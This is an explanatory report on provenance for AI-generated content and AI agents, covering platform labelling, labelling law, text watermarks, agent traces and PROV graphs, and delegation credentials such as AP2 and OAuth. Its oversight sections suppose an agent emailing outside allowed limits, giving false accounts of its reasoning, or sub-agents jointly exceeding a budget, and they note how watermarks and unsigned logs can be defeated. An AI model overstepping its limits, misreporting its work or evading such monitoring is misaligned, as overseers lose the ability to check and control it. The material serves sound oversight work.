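Platforms can't read some records because the specification keeps changing. Google and OpenAI use different versions of it, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's simpler one. Google Photos supports versions 2.1 and 2.2, according to Google, although the C2PA specification had reached version 2.4 by April 2026. Google Photos also can't read manifests that a program stores online instead of in the file.

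Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of C2PA's main promoters, told Indicator that many platforms read provenance records but sometimes use them only internally. The labels that platforms do show may be easy to miss. When The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube disclosed its origin, in a description that viewers had to open. A year earlier, Meta had moved its label for AI-edited pictures into a menu.

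### Do platforms have a reason to label?

Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and need only the will to do it. Hany Farid, who studies image forensics at Berkeley, said the first audit suggested that disclosure was not the platforms' highest priority.

Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute that audit's results, and said their labelling was a work in progress and would improve. Labelling on Pinterest and TikTok did improve over the next five months. Google and LinkedIn didn't answer Indicator's questions.

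When Meta signed a European code on labelling in July 2026, it warned that a growing array of labels could end up "overwhelming people", PPC Land reports. Photographers had complained about Meta's own labels in 2024. It had put "Made with AI" on photographs that people had only retouched, because an editing program had left a tag in the file. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" after the complaints.

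This is a good argument against labelling every minor edit, but it can't explain Instagram's results, because labelling a fully synthetic picture from OpenAI would confuse viewers no more than labelling one from Meta. Technical difficulty is also a weak excuse for the largest platforms, since the software for reading manifests is free and LinkedIn already reads them from two generators.

Some of the inconsistency in labelling is unrelated to metadata. Meta labelled only some copies of an audio clip in which two Iraqi Kurdish politicians appeared to discuss rigging an election (Euronews, 2025). Its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, called this "incoherent and unjustifiable".

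Platforms that earn their income from engagement may also lose money by labelling AI content. Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026*, a guide for advertisers, warns that AI labels reduce engagement, especially on emotional content. Billo sells videos made by human creators, so it has a commercial interest in this claim.

Platforms have some reason to label content. TikTok wouldn't have labelled billions of items without one, and platforms want to avoid scandals over deepfakes. But platforms that miss labels have suffered little for it, unlike websites with faulty certificates.

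### What viewers make of labels

DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* questions the assumption behind many labelling schemes that a visible warning will build trust and prevent deception. The experimental evidence on this is mixed.

In 2023, Kevin Feng of the University of Washington and colleagues, some of them at Adobe, published an online experiment with 595 people in the US and UK. They showed participants social media posts with provenance details for the pictures. The details made people more doubtful of deceptive pictures, especially when the details revealed that someone had combined several images. But many participants confused the reliability of the record with the truth of the post, and some stopped believing honest pictures when the record was incomplete or invalid. Content Credentials run this last risk whenever a website compresses a picture.

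Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested labels on headlines with nearly 5,000 people. The label "AI-generated" made participants less likely to believe a headline or want to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants apparently assumed that an AI had written the article without human help. A label that discloses only the use of AI therefore makes readers trust honest publishers somewhat less, even if their articles are accurate.

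A viewer can also believe a label and still be influenced by the video. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky of the University of Bristol showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many who believed a warning that the video was fake still relied on the video when they judged the person's guilt.

Labelling only some AI-generated pictures may mislead people about the rest. In a 2020 study by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines that had no warning. It is uncertain whether AI labels have the same effect. If they do, Instagram's 14% labelling rate could make people trust the other 86% more than they would if there were no labels at all.

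Experimenters usually display the label prominently, and participants know they are in a study. Someone scrolling through a feed may not notice the label, so these results probably overstate the effects of labels in practice, both good and bad.

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU granted this extension in an amending regulation published nine days before the obligations began. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Nobody has to label content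 they published before the rules applied.

Article 50 also requires organisations that use AI systems to visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest.

A voluntary code explains how to comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) dates the final version to 10 June. AI companies that sign it agree to combine digitally signed metadata with invisible watermarks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). C2PA's manifests are an obvious way to provide the signed metadata. A company that doesn't sign has to convince national authorities that its own methods are adequate, and Commission officials say each authority will assess this individually.

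About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Apple, Adobe and TikTok are not on the European Commission's list. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) presents the code as a continuation of Google's work on C2PA and SynthID, which Apple and OpenAI are also adopting.

California and China have adopted different rules. California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and amended it in October 2025. China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025.

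| | EU, Article 50 | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Must mark output so that programs can detect it | From August 2026, those with over a million monthly users must hide a disclosure in the file, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool | Must add a visible label and a record in the file's metadata |
| Platforms that host the content | No duty merely for hosting it | From January 2027, large ones must read provenance data, show it to users and not knowingly remove it | Must check the metadata and label the post |
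| Camera makers | No duty | From January 2028, must offer to embed provenance data | No duty |
| Text | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

The second row is the most relevant to the failures that Indicator found. The EU's Article 50 would require Meta to mark the pictures its generator makes, but it doesn't require Instagram to read OpenAI's manifests. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes a looser duty, listing deepfake labelling among the measures that the largest platforms may need to take against serious risks. California's 2027 rule addresses these failures much more directly, since it covers both ignoring a record and stripping it.

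China goes further. Platforms there have to label a post as AI-generated if the file's metadata discloses AI, as "possibly" AI-generated if only the user declares it, and as "suspected" if the platform finds only other traces of AI. Platforms therefore have to look for unmarked AI content, which will catch more of it but also produce more false accusations. Billo reports that in April 2026 China's internet regulator warned three of ByteDance's AI services over missing labels and ordered them to fix the problem.

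California's requirement for detection tools may be hard to enforce. In August 2026, the month it was due to take effect, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, though the law may not apply to all of them. It found six and fooled five of them. The UK has no such law but was considering one in March 2026, according to Indicator's *AI labels*.

### Marking AI-generated text

Text is the hardest kind of content to mark, because people copy it out of files. If an AI company delivers a language model's answer as a PDF with a signed manifest, and a user pastes a paragraph from it into an email, the email does not include the manifest.

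C2PA also allows a signer to embed a manifest in plain text as a string of invisible characters. These can survive copying and pasting, but many programs delete unusual characters, and retyping the text removes them. After any edit, the text no longer matches the hash.

The EU's rules allow for such problems by requiring methods to be effective and robust only "as far as technically feasible", according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The AI Act also exempts systems that assist with standard editing, such as grammar checkers. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that companies should be careful about relying on the exemptions, since the Commission's guidelines describe them in more detail and may narrow them.

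The requirement to label text visibly has a large exception. If an editor at Dana's newspaper reviews the AI-written article and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility for it, the article needs no label. This makes sense if the aim is to ensure that someone answers for what the article says. But readers won't know whether a model wrote it, and nobody outside the newspaper can easily tell how carefully the editor read it. China has no similar exception for news. It requires a visible notice in the text itself. Users can delete the notice, but the rules forbid doing so to deceive.

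A watermark in the choice of words survives copying better. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland described a simple method in 2023:

1. Before the model writes each word, a program combines the previous word with a secret key and hashes them. It uses the result to select half of the vocabulary, called the green words.
2. The program makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green word.
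3. To check a text, someone with the key repeats the first step for every word and counts how many are green.

About half the words in a human-written text will be green by chance. If the program raises the share to 70%, a 200-word text will have about 140 green words, and the probability of getting that many by chance is less than one in ten million. A 20-word sentence will have about 14, and a teacher who treated every sentence with that many as AI-written would wrongly flag about 6% of human-written ones. The method therefore works for essays and reports, but not for a single claim with a citation.

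It also works only when the text can be worded in more than one way. If Dana asks for the exact wording of a law, the program can't favour green words without introducing errors. Rewriting the text with another model, or translating it, removes most of the mark.

Google uses a more elaborate version, SynthID Text, in Gemini. It tested the watermark on nearly 20 million answers in 2024, and users rated the marked answers about as highly as the unmarked ones, so quality is not much of an obstacle. But checking a watermark requires a key or detector from the company that applied it. An editor who receives an article from an unknown chatbot would have to try one company after another, and text from a model without a watermark would pass every check.

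## Provenance graphs and traces of AI agents' work, 2025 and 2026

A watermark can help show that a model wrote a paragraph, but it can't show which files the model read or which programs it ran beforehand. An AI agent may take dozens of such steps before it answers, and an overseer often needs to examine the steps more than the answer. The software that runs the agent can record these steps because every message between the model and its tools passes through that software.

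An AI agent's run leaves behind the user's request, the text of each call to the model and its reply, the inputs and results of each tool, any documents that a search returned, notes saved in the agent's memory for later sessions, and its messages to other agents. Developers mainly organise this material as a trace or as a graph in the PROV vocabulary. A trace is a list of timed, nested steps. Engineers have long used traces to find the slow or failing parts of a website. A PROV graph connects each file or message to the steps that produced and used it.

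### A short run as a trace

Suppose Dana asks her newspaper's AI agent for a captioned chart of burglaries in the city. The model first requests a search of the newspaper's archive and a download of the statistics office's latest figures. The search returns an old article. The download tool saves the figures as `burglary.csv` and gives the model only the file's name. The model then has a plotting tool draw the chart, and finally writes the caption.

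OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that develops common formats for monitoring data, has names for these steps. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a monitoring program might display the run like this:

```
invoke_agent  news-helper             0.0 – 9.0 s
    chat  model-a                     0.1 – 1.2 s
    retrieval  newspaper-archive      1.3 – 1.6 s
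    execute_tool  download_file       1.3 – 2.4 s
    chat  model-a                     2.5 – 4.0 s
    execute_tool  draw_chart          4.1 – 5.3 s
    chat  model-a                     5.4 – 8.9 s
```

Each line is a span, OpenTelemetry's term for one timed step, and the indented spans took place within `invoke_agent`. A span also has fields for details such as the AI agent's name and version, the conversation and the type of any error. Separate fields record the model that the program requested and the model that answered, which helps an overseer find out which model produced an output. The provider's name is less reliable, because the recording software fills in a best guess and programs can reach several companies' models through the same interface.

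By default, the trace would omit most of what an investigator wants to read. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advise against recording instructions, prompts and outputs unless the user opts in, because this text takes up storage, may fall under privacy rules and may need tighter access controls than other monitoring data. Tool inputs, tool results and the list of documents a search returns are also opt-in. Dana's editor could therefore see that the AI agent searched the archive, but not which article it found. For systems in everyday use, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting a reference to it in the trace, but the spring 2026 version didn't yet define a standard format for that reference.

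### The same run as a graph

In PROV-N, the main statements about the run are:

```
wasGeneratedBy(ex:article, ex:search)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:dataset, ex:download)

used(ex:call2, ex:question)
used(ex:call2, ex:article)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:request, ex:call2)

used(ex:draw, ex:request)
used(ex:draw, ex:dataset)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:chart, ex:draw)

used(ex:call3, ex:article)
used(ex:call3, ex:chart)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:caption, ex:call3)
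```

Here `ex:call2` and `ex:call3` are the second and third calls to the model, and `ex:request` is the model's instruction to the plotting tool.

Suppose the newspaper then discovers that the archived article contains a wrong figure. Could that figure have reached the chart?

The editor can see from the trace that the search ended at 1.6 seconds and the drawing began at 4.1, so the drawing could have used the search's result. The trace shows no other connection between the two steps except that they belong to the same run. If the developer had turned on recording of tool inputs and results, the editor could see that the plotting tool received `burglary.csv` and match that name to the download by hand, which is easy with six steps but tedious with a thousand.

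With the graph, the editor can run a query that works backwards from the chart. It goes from each item to the step that produced it, and then to everything that step used:

```
SELECT ?source
WHERE { ex:chart (prov:wasGeneratedBy/prov:used)+ ?source }
```

The query returns the request, the dataset, Dana's question and the article. The article is listed because the model had read it before writing the request, so its wrong figure could have got into the chart only through the request. The editor opens the request and finds the file name, a chart type and a range of years, but no burglary figures. The article may have influenced the choice of years, but its wrong figure isn't in the chart. The caption needs a closer look, because the model's prompt included the article when it wrote the caption.

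The graph reduced how much the editor had to read, but only because the recording software had kept the request and noted every input. If the developer had left those out, the graph would have been no more useful than the trace.

### PROV-AGENT and the 3D printer

The best-known extension of PROV for this purpose comes from Oak Ridge and Argonne, two US national laboratories where AI agents are starting to take part in long scientific workflows. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, complain that existing tools usually store prompts and responses separately from the rest of the workflow, so a scientist can't follow a mistaken decision into the simulation that relied on it. PROV-AGENT puts both in one graph. Its main new classes are:

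| Class | PROV type | In Dana's run |
|---|---|---|
| `AIAgent` | PROV agent | The newspaper's AI agent |
| `AgentTool` | Activity | One use of the plotting tool |
| `AIModelInvocation` | Activity | One call to the model |
| `AIModel` | Entity | The model's name, provider and settings |
| `Prompt`, `ResponseData` | Entity | The text sent to the model and its reply |
| `DomainData` | Entity | The dataset and the chart |
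| `SchedulingData`, `TelemetryData` | Entity | Which computer ran a step, and how hard it worked |

Souza and colleagues capture the records by building on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools. Every MCP tool has defined inputs and outputs, so a program can log them without knowing what the tool does.

1. When the server that offers the tools starts, Oak Ridge's provenance software, Flowcept, creates a record for the AI agent with an identifier and a name.
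2. The developer adds one line above the code of each tool. Whenever the tool runs, Flowcept logs its inputs and outputs.
3. The developer also puts a wrapper around the model, which logs each prompt and response together with the model's name, provider and settings.
4. If a tool relied on a call to the model, Flowcept connects the two with `wasInformedBy`.
5. A central service converts everything to the extended PROV format and stores it while the workflow is still running.

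A tool without the extra line leaves no such record, and neither does a call that bypasses the wrapper. PROV-AGENT also links the responsible person or organisation to a whole campaign of work, and links each decision to the AI agent. An overseer can't tell from these links whether a person approved a particular decision.

The test case was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge. After each layer, a supercomputer simulation predicts the effects of several possible settings for the next one, another program scores them, and GPT-4o picks one. Each choice is an input to the next, so one bad choice could spoil the rest of a part with thousands of layers.

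Souza and colleagues demonstrate five queries, including one that retrieves the prompt and response behind a surprising choice and one that finds the later steps a choice affected. They ran the queries on an imitation of the printer's workflow because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished. They call the evaluation preliminary and give no figures for accuracy, speed or the extra load on the system. The demonstration is good evidence that developers can build and search such a graph, but not that scientists find errors faster with it.

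### Recording what an AI agent was not allowed to do

Suppose Dana's AI agent also tries to email the chart to someone outside the newspaper, and a safeguard stops it. The attempt produces no email and changes no file, so a query that works backwards from an output won't find it. An ordinary log may contain an error message, but a broken mail server could produce a similar one.

Aryan and Ekaputra, in *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*, therefore give a refused action its own record. In their format, slightly simplified, the attempt would look like this:

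```
ex:action7
    ag:tool             "send_email" ;
    ag:status           "blocked" ;
    ag:reason           "no email to outside addresses" ;
    ag:policyDecision   "deny" ;
    prov:wasInformedBy  ex:action6 .
```

With such records, an overseer can distinguish a safeguard that worked from a tool that broke, and can notice an AI agent that keeps attempting forbidden things. A run with no refusals is harder to interpret, because the agent may have behaved well or somebody may have switched the safeguards off. Recording approvals as well would help to show which happened. According to *Codex CLI Observability* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI's coding assistant Codex already logs whether each tool request was approved, denied or aborted, and where the decision came from. OpenTelemetry's fields for tool calls include an error type but no permission decision.

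Aryan and Ekaputra built a small coding assistant that follows a flowchart in which it runs the tests, analyses the errors, applies a fix and tests again. The software that executes the flowchart writes each step to a PROV graph. Prepared queries show why a run went as it did, why an action didn't go ahead and what an edit affected. The query about edits finds other actions that used the same file, whether or not the edit affected them. A fourth query is meant to show what would have happened otherwise, but so far it only suggests steps to replay.

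Their example is weak at showing who was responsible for each action. It uses `wasAssociatedWith`, PROV's relation between an activity and the PROV agent responsible for it, to link each action to the run instead of to a person or an AI agent. Separate approval records can show who allowed or refused a risky action.

The study has four research questions, and has answered only one so far:

| Research question | Status |
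|---|---|
| How accurately do the queries reconstruct the AI agent's decisions and refusals? | Planned |
| How long do the runs and queries take? | Measured |
| Do the explanations help developers more than text logs do? | Planned |
| Which parts of the design improve the explanations? | Planned |

For the measurements, the assistant fixed failing tests in one small Python project, five times under each of three retry settings. All 15 runs succeeded, and the median times per setting ranged from 4.2 to 5.5 seconds. The query about refused actions took a median of 31 milliseconds, and the other two took about 13. These queries are fast enough for interactive use, but the largest graph had only 2,058 statements, and a day's work by a large team of AI agents would produce far more. Aryan and Ekaputra report no runs with the recording switched off, so it is unclear how much it slows the assistant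 down.

### Which relations PROV lacks

The survey by Wang and colleagues covers 71 works on recording, checking and controlling what AI agents do, 24 of them from 2026. It proposes nine relations for such records and compares them with PROV:

| Relation | Does PROV have it? | Example from Dana's run |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Yes | The plotting tool read the dataset |
| Generate | Yes | The plotting tool produced the chart |
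| Derive | Yes | The chart's content comes from the dataset |
| Depend on | In a weaker form | The model would have written a different caption without the article |
| Trigger | In a weaker form | The model's request caused the plotting tool to run |
| Update | In a weaker form | A new note replaced an old one in the AI agent's memory |
| Invalidate | In a weaker form | A correction makes a note unreliable, although the note still exists |
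| Support | No | The dataset backs up the caption |
| Contradict | No | The dataset and the article disagree |

PROV has no relations for support or contradiction because it describes how things came about, and these two relations depend on the things' content. The four relations in the middle of the table need more precise definitions. For example, PROV's `used` doesn't show whether a document in a model's prompt affected the answer.

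Software can log use and generation as they happen, but it cannot log dependence. To find out whether the caption depended on the article, somebody has to remove the article from the prompt, repeat the step and see whether the caption changes. They would probably have to do this several times, since a model's answers vary between attempts. To establish support, a person or another model has to read the source and the claim. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend logging whole steps and using the remaining resources for replays and human judgements rather than finer logs. This seems right, because logging every token that the 3D printer's model produced wouldn't reveal whether the scores in its prompt determined its choice.

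The survey identifies three gaps in the field:

- Few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses. One typically records steps, another checks claims against sources and a third blocks unsafe tool calls.
- None of the 25 entries in the survey's catalogue of benchmarks tests the whole chain, from evidence and tool results through memory to an action and its repair.
- Hardly any work reports protecting its traces against tampering. The survey found no mention of signatures or attestation in its descriptions of monitoring and provenance systems, so whoever runs the AI agent may be able to edit, shorten or reorder the log.

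Unprotected logs are adequate for a developer debugging their own AI agent, but an outside auditor needs tamper-evident records. The survey may understate how common such protection is, because Wang and colleagues found their 71 works by following citations from 15 starting points, and commercial products may have protections that no paper describes.

### Why companies prefer traces

Traces are already common in commercial products, while PROV-AGENT and the Vienna coding assistant come from research groups. VS Code Copilot, Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can export monitoring data in OpenTelemetry's format, according to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, although Claude Code's traces were still in beta. GitHub follows OpenTelemetry's advice and leaves prompts, responses and tool arguments out of Copilot's monitoring data by default.

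Convenience explains much of this. Many companies already monitor their websites and databases with OpenTelemetry, and Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability* points out that failures rarely stay within the model, so engineers want to see its calls alongside everything else. They can also use a trace the day they record it to see which step was slow or expensive. Scientific workflow systems adopted PROV for a similar reason. RDF gives engineers little immediate help. A useful graph also needs consistent names for every file and message, while a span only has to identify the step that contains it.

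Official status seems to matter less for adoption. Developers of coding assistants adopted OpenTelemetry's unfinished AI conventions, although PROV has been a finished standard since 2013. OpenTelemetry still marked the conventions as in development when it moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. They had no official release by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026).

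Engineers who monitor websites often keep only a sample of their traces, which would be dangerous for oversight. Google's Dapper, the 2010 system that modern tracing descends from, kept one trace in 1,024, according to Kovrr's *OTel Report 2026* (2026). A slow page will be slow again and appear in a later sample, but at that rate the newspaper would have a 99.9% chance of discarding the only trace of an unauthorised payment. A company can avoid this by keeping every trace in which an AI agent used a tool, if it will pay for the storage.

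### Turning a trace into a graph

A company can also record traces and convert the ones that it needs to investigate. A program could do this in four steps:

1. It turns each span into a PROV activity with a start and end time.
2. It turns the span's inputs and outputs into separate entities. As Wang and colleagues note, this always means splitting records, because a log entry usually holds a tool call and its result together.
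3. It connects them with `used` and `wasGeneratedBy`.
4. It compares hashes. If the output of one step has the same hash as the input of another, the program treats them as one entity.

The last step would connect the download in Dana's run to the chart only if the tools had hashed the file itself, because the trace contains only its name. The program can't recover inputs that nobody recorded, so the developer has to decide before the run to keep either their contents or their hashes. Hashes take up less space, and they reveal less unless the input is easy to guess.

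A graph converted from a trace would show use and generation, but not dependence or support. A graph that the software recorded directly would have the same limits, so for most runs a company would lose little by starting from a trace.

Memory is the main exception. If the AI agent saves the note "burglary has doubled" from the faulty article and relies on it a week later, the trace of the later run begins with Dana's new question and shows a memory lookup, but not where the note came from. The program can follow the note back to the article only if it has both traces and the note has the same identifier in both. Wang and colleagues found that memory systems rarely keep this history themselves.

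It is also uncertain how much a graph helps the people who read it. Aryan and Ekaputra plan a user study in which developers would debug the same runs with either text logs or explanations from the graph, to compare how quickly and correctly they find the fault with each. If the logs work about as well, converting traces to graphs would be worthwhile mainly for long runs and for automatic searches across many runs.

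### Does written reasoning explain an action?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Suppose Dana's AI agent writes, "The archived article may be outdated, so I will use the official figures." It would be natural to record this as the reason for its choice. One PROV-AGENT query does something similar, retrieving the model's response to show the reasoning behind a decision about the second printed layer.

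Wang and colleagues argue against treating an AI agent's written reasoning as an explanation, because it is the model's output rather than an observation of the computation that led to the action. They grade the links in a record by origin: logged by the software, inferred afterwards by a person or model, or asserted by the AI agent. They consider the agent's assertions the weakest, and these include any reason taken from its written reasoning. A model can act on a note in its memory without mentioning it, or cite a document it didn't use.

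The text is still worth keeping because it is part of what happened, and if a later call to the model included it in the prompt, it may have affected what the model did next. PROV can represent the text as an entity that one call produced and another used, without any claim about motives. An overseer can also compare the text with the logged steps. If the model wrote that it had checked the official figures but the trace contains no download, the overseer has found a false statement. The text may also reveal a plan that the agent's actions don't show, because the agent abandoned it or the run ended too soon.

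The record should therefore include the reasoning, marked as the model's own statement, but without a link that marks it as the cause of the action. Some AI companies provide only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out the sentence that matters, so the record should label it as a summary. To find out whether the AI agent chose the official figures because the article looked outdated, Dana's editor can change the date on the article and run the step again.

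## Credentials that show whom an AI agent acts for, 2025 and 2026

A trace can show Dana's editor that the newspaper's AI agent tried to send an email, but not that anyone had allowed it to. PROV's `actedOnBehalfOf` doesn't establish permission either. Since 2025, companies and standards bodies have proposed credentials that an AI agent would show before it acts. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) counts several dozen drafts by individuals at the IETF alone.

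### Four questions about an AI agent

When an AI agent asks an online bookshop to send an atlas and charge it to Dana's card, the shop may want to know four things:

1. Which software is this?
2. Which running copy of it is this? A company may run thousands of copies at once, and an attacker may have hijacked one of them.
3. For whom does it act?
4. What may it do?

Which software made a request, whether to allow it and who authorized it are separate questions. Flanagan (2026) argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software made a request reveals very little about whether to allow it. A shop can also confirm that an AI agent has permission without learning who gave it.

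Different organisations may answer each question, so a single request can carry several credentials. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Credential Verification for Workload and Agentic Systems*, propose rules for combining them. If the shop can't check a credential, perhaps because the issuer's server is down, it records the result as "indeterminate" instead of valid or invalid. The shop should not allow a high-risk request by default if any result is indeterminate. The AI agent can also sign a list of the credentials it sent, so that the shop notices if somebody removes one on the way.

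### Signed requests from bots

Websites used to recognise bots by a name in the request, which any program can copy, or by their internet addresses, which change. Web Bot Auth, which an IETF group took up in 2025, uses signatures instead. A company publishes its bot's public keys on its website. The bot signs part of every request, including the site's name and an expiry time, and the site checks the signature with the published key. Someone who copies the signature can't use it on another site or after it expires.

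OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests in this way since 2025, and Cloudflare, which protects many websites from unwanted traffic, checks such signatures. From the signature, the bookshop learns that OpenAI's software sent the request, but not that Dana asked for an atlas. Operators who want their bots to pass for people won't sign the requests.

### A €100 allowance and a €34 atlas

Dana lets her AI assistant spend up to €100 at a bookshop, a florist or a wine shop on leaving presents for a colleague. The assistant starts a sub-agent, a second AI agent that handles part of the task, and lets it spend up to €40 at the bookshop. The sub-agent finds an atlas for €34.

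Three signed records could carry this permission to the bookshop. The layout is simplified and doesn't follow any one standard:

```
Record 1, signed with Dana's key
  Given to:     the assistant's public key
  May spend:    up to €100
  Where:        bookshop, florist, wine shop
  May pass on:  yes, once
  Expires:      5 December, 18:00

Record 2, signed with the assistant's key
  Follows:      hash of record 1
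  Given to:     the sub-agent's public key
  May spend:    up to €40
  Where:        bookshop
  May pass on:  no
  Expires:      5 December, 15:00

Record 3, signed with the sub-agent's key
  Follows:      hash of record 2
  Pays:         €34 to the bookshop
  For:          hash of the bookshop's signed order
  Signed:       5 December, 14:20
```

The bookshop's software checks the chain from the top:

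1. It checks the signature on record 1 and confirms that it accepts whoever vouches for Dana's key.
2. It checks record 2 with the key named in record 1, and record 3 with the key named in record 2.
3. It hashes records 1 and 2 and compares the results with the hashes in the records that follow them.
4. It confirms that record 2 allows no more than record 1. The amount is smaller, the bookshop is on Dana's list, the expiry is earlier, and Dana allowed one further step.
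5. It confirms that the purchase falls within record 2 and that the order is the one it signed.
6. It checks that nobody has revoked any of the permissions.

A thief who copies records 1 and 2 can't use them, because record 3 needs the sub-agent's private key. The hash of the order limits the sub-agent's approval to that purchase.

### The rule that authority can only shrink

The fourth check is the most important one for an overseer, because it stops an AI agent from handing on more power than it received. Diaconu, Yannuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain AuthZ Information sharing for Agents*, an IETF draft mostly from Cisco, define the rule as an intersection. The sub-agent may do only what four separate limits all allow:

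| Limit | Amount | Shops |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant may pass on | €100 | Bookshop, florist, wine shop |
| What the sub-agent's own credential allows | €60 | Any |
| What the assistant grants for this task | €40 | Bookshop |
| What the bookshop accepts from AI agents | €200 | Bookshop |
| Result | €40 | Bookshop |

For amounts, the result is the smallest number in the column. If the assistant granted €150 by mistake, the sub-agent could still spend only €60. Diaconu and colleagues also require each step to leave a record of who delegated to whom, when, for how long and with what limits. Each record includes a hash that ties it to the earlier steps. By default, an AI agent may not delegate.

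The rule doesn't stop several sub-agents from overspending together. If the assistant gives €40 each to three of them, every chain passes the check, because 40 is less than 100, but the three can spend €120. Somebody has to keep a running total, and a shop can't do that if it sees only one of the chains.

The shop's software also has to recognise every limit. Under the draft by Diaconu and colleagues, a program should ignore any additional claim that it doesn't recognise. This is sensible for a claim that only adds information, but if Dana's company added its own claim meaning "no alcohol", a wine shop's software could ignore it and accept the order.

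### Payment mandates in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is stricter about unknown limits. A program must treat any limit it doesn't recognise as failed. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls the signed records mandates and writes them as SD-JWT credentials. Record 1 corresponds to an open mandate, in which the user sets limits for a later purchase, and Record 3 to a closed mandate, which approves one particular purchase. If Dana is present at the checkout, she can approve the closed mandate herself.

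Each mandate comes in two parts. The bookshop receives the checkout mandate, which covers the goods, and the companies that handle the payment receive the payment mandate, which covers the amount and the card. Each party checks its own part, so the bookshop doesn't need to see Dana's spending limit.

AP2 has a budget limit for repeated purchases, and whoever checks it has to add up earlier payments. For a single purchase, AP2 forbids the AI agent's software from approving a second order unless the first has failed. Payment companies may reject overlapping orders but don't have to. The rule for the agent's software works if an attacker has only fooled the language model and ordinary code still guards the signing key, but not if the attacker controls the whole program.

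AP2 has no counterpart to record 2. Its designers consider delegation between AI agents possible but leave it out of the current version. A developer would have to add it from another draft, such as the one by Diaconu and colleagues. Some details also need work. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines AP2's amount limit as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition uses 100.50. Two programs that interpreted the unit differently would apply limits that differ by a factor of 100.

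Under UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, a shop must refuse a checkout without a mandate once both sides have announced that they support mandates. An attacker therefore can't avoid the checks by leaving the mandate out.

### Who signs for Dana?

Dana's signature is only as good as the screen on which she gave her approval. AP2 requires this screen to run on ordinary code, without a language model, so that the assistant can't show her one text and sign another. It allows two ways to produce the signature:

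- An organisation such as a bank gives Dana a credential, and her wallet app uses it to sign the mandate. The shop has to trust the bank.
- The AI company shows Dana the mandate in its own app and signs with its own key. The shop has to trust the AI company.

The second way is simpler because Dana doesn't need a credential from anyone. But the signature then proves only that the AI company said Dana agreed. If she later denies agreeing, the main evidence of what she approved comes from the same company that built the assistant.

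KYA-OS ("Know Your Agent Operating System") uses DIDs and verifiable credentials for tasks beyond payments. The identity company Vouched donated it to an industry group in March 2026. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes its three levels. Level 1 works with the identifiers companies already have, level 2 adds DIDs, signed delegation and revocation, and level 3 adds permanent audit records. A company can therefore say it supports KYA-OS at level 1 without supporting signed delegation, the part an overseer needs most.

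### The OAuth route

Most companies already have another way to give software limited permission: OAuth, the system behind the screen that asks whether an app may read a user's calendar. If the user agrees, an authorisation server gives the app an access token to send with its requests. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, compares the usual kind of token to cash, because whoever steals it can often use it. A safer kind works only for software that also proves it holds a certain private key. In September 2026 the IETF's OAuth group discussed a proposal for software to prove this with the same kind of signature that Web Bot Auth uses.

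A standard from 2020, called token exchange, lets software swap one token for another that suits the next step. After two swaps, the sub-agent's token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "bookshop",
  "act": {
    "sub": "sub-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The first line names the person, and `aud` names the service that should accept the token. The outer `act` names the software acting now, and the inner one names the software that acted before it. But `act` doesn't record that Dana set a limit of €100 and the assistant set one of €40. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, add that the authorisation server writes this chain alone, without the assistant's signature to confirm that it delegated anything. They propose a new field to record the limits at each step.

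The bookshop has its own authorisation server, which doesn't automatically recognise Dana's. Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) explains how a newer specification connects the two. The AI agent first requests a short-lived grant from Dana's server, addressed to the bookshop's server. It presents the grant there and receives a token the bookshop accepts. The bookshop's server must already trust Dana's. According to Sweeney, this method preserves identities from one organisation to the next but doesn't restrict what each step may do.

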